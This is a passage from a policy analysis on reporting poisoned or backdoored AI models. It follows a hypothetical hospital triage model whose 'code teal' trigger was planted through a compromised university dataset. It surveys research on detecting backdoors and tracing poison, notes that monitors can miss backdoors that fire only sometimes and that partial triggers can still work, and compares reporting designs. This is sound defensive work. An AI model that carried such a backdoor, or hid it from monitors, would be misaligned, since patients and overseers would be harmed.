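Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) took another approach in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They trained a clean model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. One test backdoor responded to gushing enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts that matched this trigger produced enormous differences, and related prompts produced slight ones. A developer could use this method to learn the general subject of a trigger without guessing its wording, but would then need more time to find the exact phrase.

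None of these three methods would help a hospital that uses the model only through the developer's online service, because they all require the model's files. The hospital could monitor inputs and outputs instead, but false alarms would be a problem. In tests of one monitor on clean models, *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 5.2% to 7.6%. At those rates, a hospital that ranks 200 patients a day would get 10 to 15 false alarms daily. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes another monitor, attributes most of that monitor's false alarms to short, harmless replies, and warns that the monitor can miss backdoors that fire only sometimes.

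Poisoned data is easier to find once somebody has an example of the harm. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on data that included known poison. They then ranked the training examples by their likely influence on the response to a prompt that set off the backdoor. At least 99.9% of the top 100 examples were poisoned, compared with under 10% for the best older method.

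Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, did something similar for models that write code. For most attacks, they hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. Their system starts from one bad output that a user has reported, summarises what makes the code unsafe, searches the training files for similar code and asks a language model to judge the closest matches. They report high accuracy and few false identifications. But they assume that users report honestly and that a backdoor caused the bad output. In June, the developer of the triage model doesn't know whether a backdoor caused its bad output.

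Neither team measured how long a real company would take. Their results suggest that the search could be quick, and that a company would spend most of the 53 days between June 11 and August 3 ruling out ordinary explanations before anyone thought to search. A company could meet a 72-hour deadline if it were allowed to list the trigger and source as "unknown" in its first report. Perhaps 30 days would be a more realistic deadline for those details, though some companies would still have nothing to add.

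### When does a company discover poison?

A deadline that started at training would usually expire before anyone had anything to report. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that health care organisations would commonly take six to 12 months to detect poisoning, and sometimes years. These estimates are expert judgements about hypothetical attacks. The "code teal" records go undetected for almost seven months, near the short end of that range.

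Waiting for proof of an attack would also be too slow. The university has no proof until August 5, so it would have no duty to report in May.

The reporting clock should start when there is specific evidence that somebody may have changed a named dataset or model without permission. The January login qualifies on May 12 because the stolen account could edit the dataset. A scanner's alarm doesn't qualify until an engineer has confirmed that the suspicious phrase changes the output. The age of the poison shouldn't matter as long as somebody still uses the dataset or a model trained on it.

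Under this definition, universities and companies would report some stolen passwords that never led to a changed record. Limiting the duty to accounts that can edit data or models used by other organisations would reduce the number of such reports.

A company could also avoid the duty by never looking for evidence. The law could require it to respond to warnings, so a developer told about the university's dataset would have to say which of its models were trained on it. Requiring the developer to find any backdoor would be much harder. Hershkovitz points out that model audits are expensive and may miss small distortions, so an honest developer could look carefully and still not find a backdoor.

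### What if the bad data looks like a mistake?

On August 3 the developer has 300 records that all contain an odd phrase and the lowest urgency label. An attacker could have planted them, but a faulty conversion script could also have inserted the phrase as a placeholder and reset the labels. If only attacks are reportable, the developer's lawyers have a good reason to wait before reporting.

Research suggests that people and AI systems often miss poisoned data or mistake it for something innocent. In *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), AI systems that worked with poisoned scientific datasets very rarely detected the poisoning. When they noticed errors, they attributed them to poor methods rather than malice. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a small test in which two doctoral students in medicine looked for poisoned passages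 among 200 medical texts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.49 when 20 texts were poisoned and 0.09 when two were. Those texts were meant for a chatbot to look up, but a reviewer of training records would face much the same task.

A model can also develop something like a backdoor without an attacker. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural Trojans". For example, an image classifier might learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and somebody could later exploit that shortcut.

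The best reply is to leave intent out of the test for whether an event must be reported. The form can offer "attack", "accident" and "unknown" as answers, so the developer can choose "unknown" on August 3 and change it two days later. Bieringer and colleagues include the attacker's intent in their form to confirm that an event belongs there, but they let reporters skip any question.

The agency would then receive some reports about broken scripts. That is acceptable, because hospitals should stop using a model trained on those records whatever the cause. The agency should keep unconfirmed cases out of its published count of attacks. The harm report doesn't depend on the cause, since two patients were injured either way.

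### What if the hospital sees only the harm?

A compromised diagnostic model may leave none of the traces that security staff can sometimes find after a break-in at a hospital's network. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that the effects may appear as worse advice at a patient's bedside instead of as an observable system event. Abtahi and colleagues add that poisoning aimed at particular groups of patients can look like a familiar health disparity, which delays suspicion further.

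The hospital therefore can't be responsible for diagnosing the attack. Its harm report should include the model's exact version, and the developer should have to tell the regulator which datasets that version was trained on. Anyone with both reports could then connect the June injuries to the break-in at the university, weeks before the developer finds the phrase.

The hospital should also send the developer the forms on which the model failed, because the tracing methods start from an example. The forms contain health data, so staff can remove identifying details, but they must keep the patients' wording because a summary might omit "code teal". Once the developer has found the phrase, the hospital can search its old forms for other patients who used it. Abtahi and colleagues warn that many institutions avoid large searches across patient records for fear of breaking privacy law, even where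 the law allows them. A reporting law could expressly permit the search for the phrase.

Hospitals also need someone to receive the question. According to *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), a coalition of more than 400 US health care organisations issued guidance in November 2025 that lists model poisoning among the threats needing dedicated incident response. For the triage case, this could simply be a rule that patient-safety staff call the security team whenever a model makes a serious error they can't explain.

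The opposite problem is just as likely. In May the university knows about a break-in but can't know which patients, if any, are at risk, so it should mark harm as "unknown" in its report.

### Who gets to know the trigger?

Publishing the phrase could help an attacker, but if it stays secret, patients could keep writing it on their forms. The best response is to warn the public about the model without revealing the phrase. A notice that a particular version may rank urgent patients too low gives hospitals enough information to stop using that version. Only people who need to test other models have to know the phrase.

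In this case, secrecy does very little good by August, because the outsider has been telling people online since June that "code teal" gets them seen faster. Once the developer knows the phrase, it could find the posts with a web search. The authorities should then warn patients immediately. The argument for secrecy is stronger when only the attacker knows the trigger and the affected hospitals need a few days to switch to manual triage.

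The phrase is harder to keep secret when the dataset is public. When the university deletes the 300 records, anyone with an older copy can compare the two versions and see what the deleted records have in common. Taking the whole dataset offline first wouldn't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The agency should therefore notify known users before the cleaned version appears, and expect the phrase to become public soon afterwards.

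*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes sharing indicators of compromise, the technical signs that help defenders recognise an attack, for each stage of the AI supply chain. Here the agency could circulate digital fingerprints of the 300 records. Other developers could then check their own copies for a match without the agency putting the phrase in a widely distributed notice. A developer that finds a match would see the phrase, but that developer needs to know it.

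Microsoft found that partial or altered triggers often still work, so engineers should test variants such as "teal" alone as well as the exact phrase. For the same reason, a hospital shouldn't rely on a filter that blocks only "code teal".

The period of secrecy also needs an end. Software companies often keep a flaw confidential until they have fixed it, but Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain a backdoor has been completely removed from a model, so the same rule could keep a poisoned model secret indefinitely. A better rule would end secrecy when hospitals have withdrawn the affected versions, or after a fixed period such as 30 days unless the agency can justify an extension.

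### One event or several?

By August 6 the authorities have security reports from the university and the developer and a harm report from the hospital. A shared case number would stop an analyst from counting one incident as three, but in June nobody knows that the hospital's report is related to the university's.

Each report should therefore get its own number when it arrives, and the authorities should be able to link reports under one case number later. Until August, the statistics would still show two unrelated events, so the authorities should label recent figures as provisional and revise them.

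### Three ways to arrange the reports

The two duties could reach the authorities in three ways, and the same timeline shows how each would perform.

If the filings are separate, the university and the developer report to the cybersecurity agency, and the hospital reports to the patient-safety regulator. Each can report as soon as it knows something. The agency can issue its warning in May, and the regulator hears about the injuries in June. But neither authority has both reports, so probably no one connects them until the developer finds the phrase in August.

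With one intake, all three organisations send their reports to a single service, which forwards each one to the right authority or to both. In June, its staff could ask the developer which data the model had learned from and match the answer to the university's report. If they did so by June 26, when the harm report is due, the developer would know where to look 38 days earlier than on the original timeline.

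The third arrangement starts with a security report and adds a harm supplement if anyone is hurt. It works well for a backdoor that a tester finds before release, because the developer only has to file one report. It works badly in June, when the hospital has no security report to add to and doesn't know that the university has filed one. If the hospital has to wait for the developer's report, the regulator may not hear about the injuries until August 6, eight weeks after the hospital traced them to the model.

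| Difficulty | Two separate filings | One intake, two authorities | Security report first, harm supplement later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late discovery | Remains | Remains, but staff can connect early clues | Remains |
| Unknown intent | Doesn't delay the harm report | Doesn't delay either report if "unknown" is an option | Delays the harm report until somebody suspects a compromise |
| Harm visible, compromise hidden | The hospital can report, but nobody connects the cases | Largely removed if reports include model and dataset versions | Made worse |
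| Secret trigger | Easier to protect, because only the security agency holds it | Needs restricted access | Needs restricted access |
| Double counting | Remains unless the authorities share case numbers | Largely removed | Largely removed, since both parts share a file |
| Main cost | Repeated work and missed connections | Building, staffing and protecting the service | Late news of injuries |

A single intake suits a poisoned model best, provided that either kind of report can open a case. Its main weakness is that a single database of working triggers would attract attackers, a concern some EU governments have already raised about a shared portal for cyber incidents. But the intake doesn't need the triggers, because developers could send trigger phrases directly to the cybersecurity agency and give the intake only a reference number.

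A country that doesn't want to build an intake could get much of its benefit from two separate filings by requiring both to include the model version, the versions of its training data and any known case number. The authorities would still have to compare their records regularly. If they did so only once a quarter, they might not connect the hospital's June report with the university's May report until after the developer had solved the case on its own.
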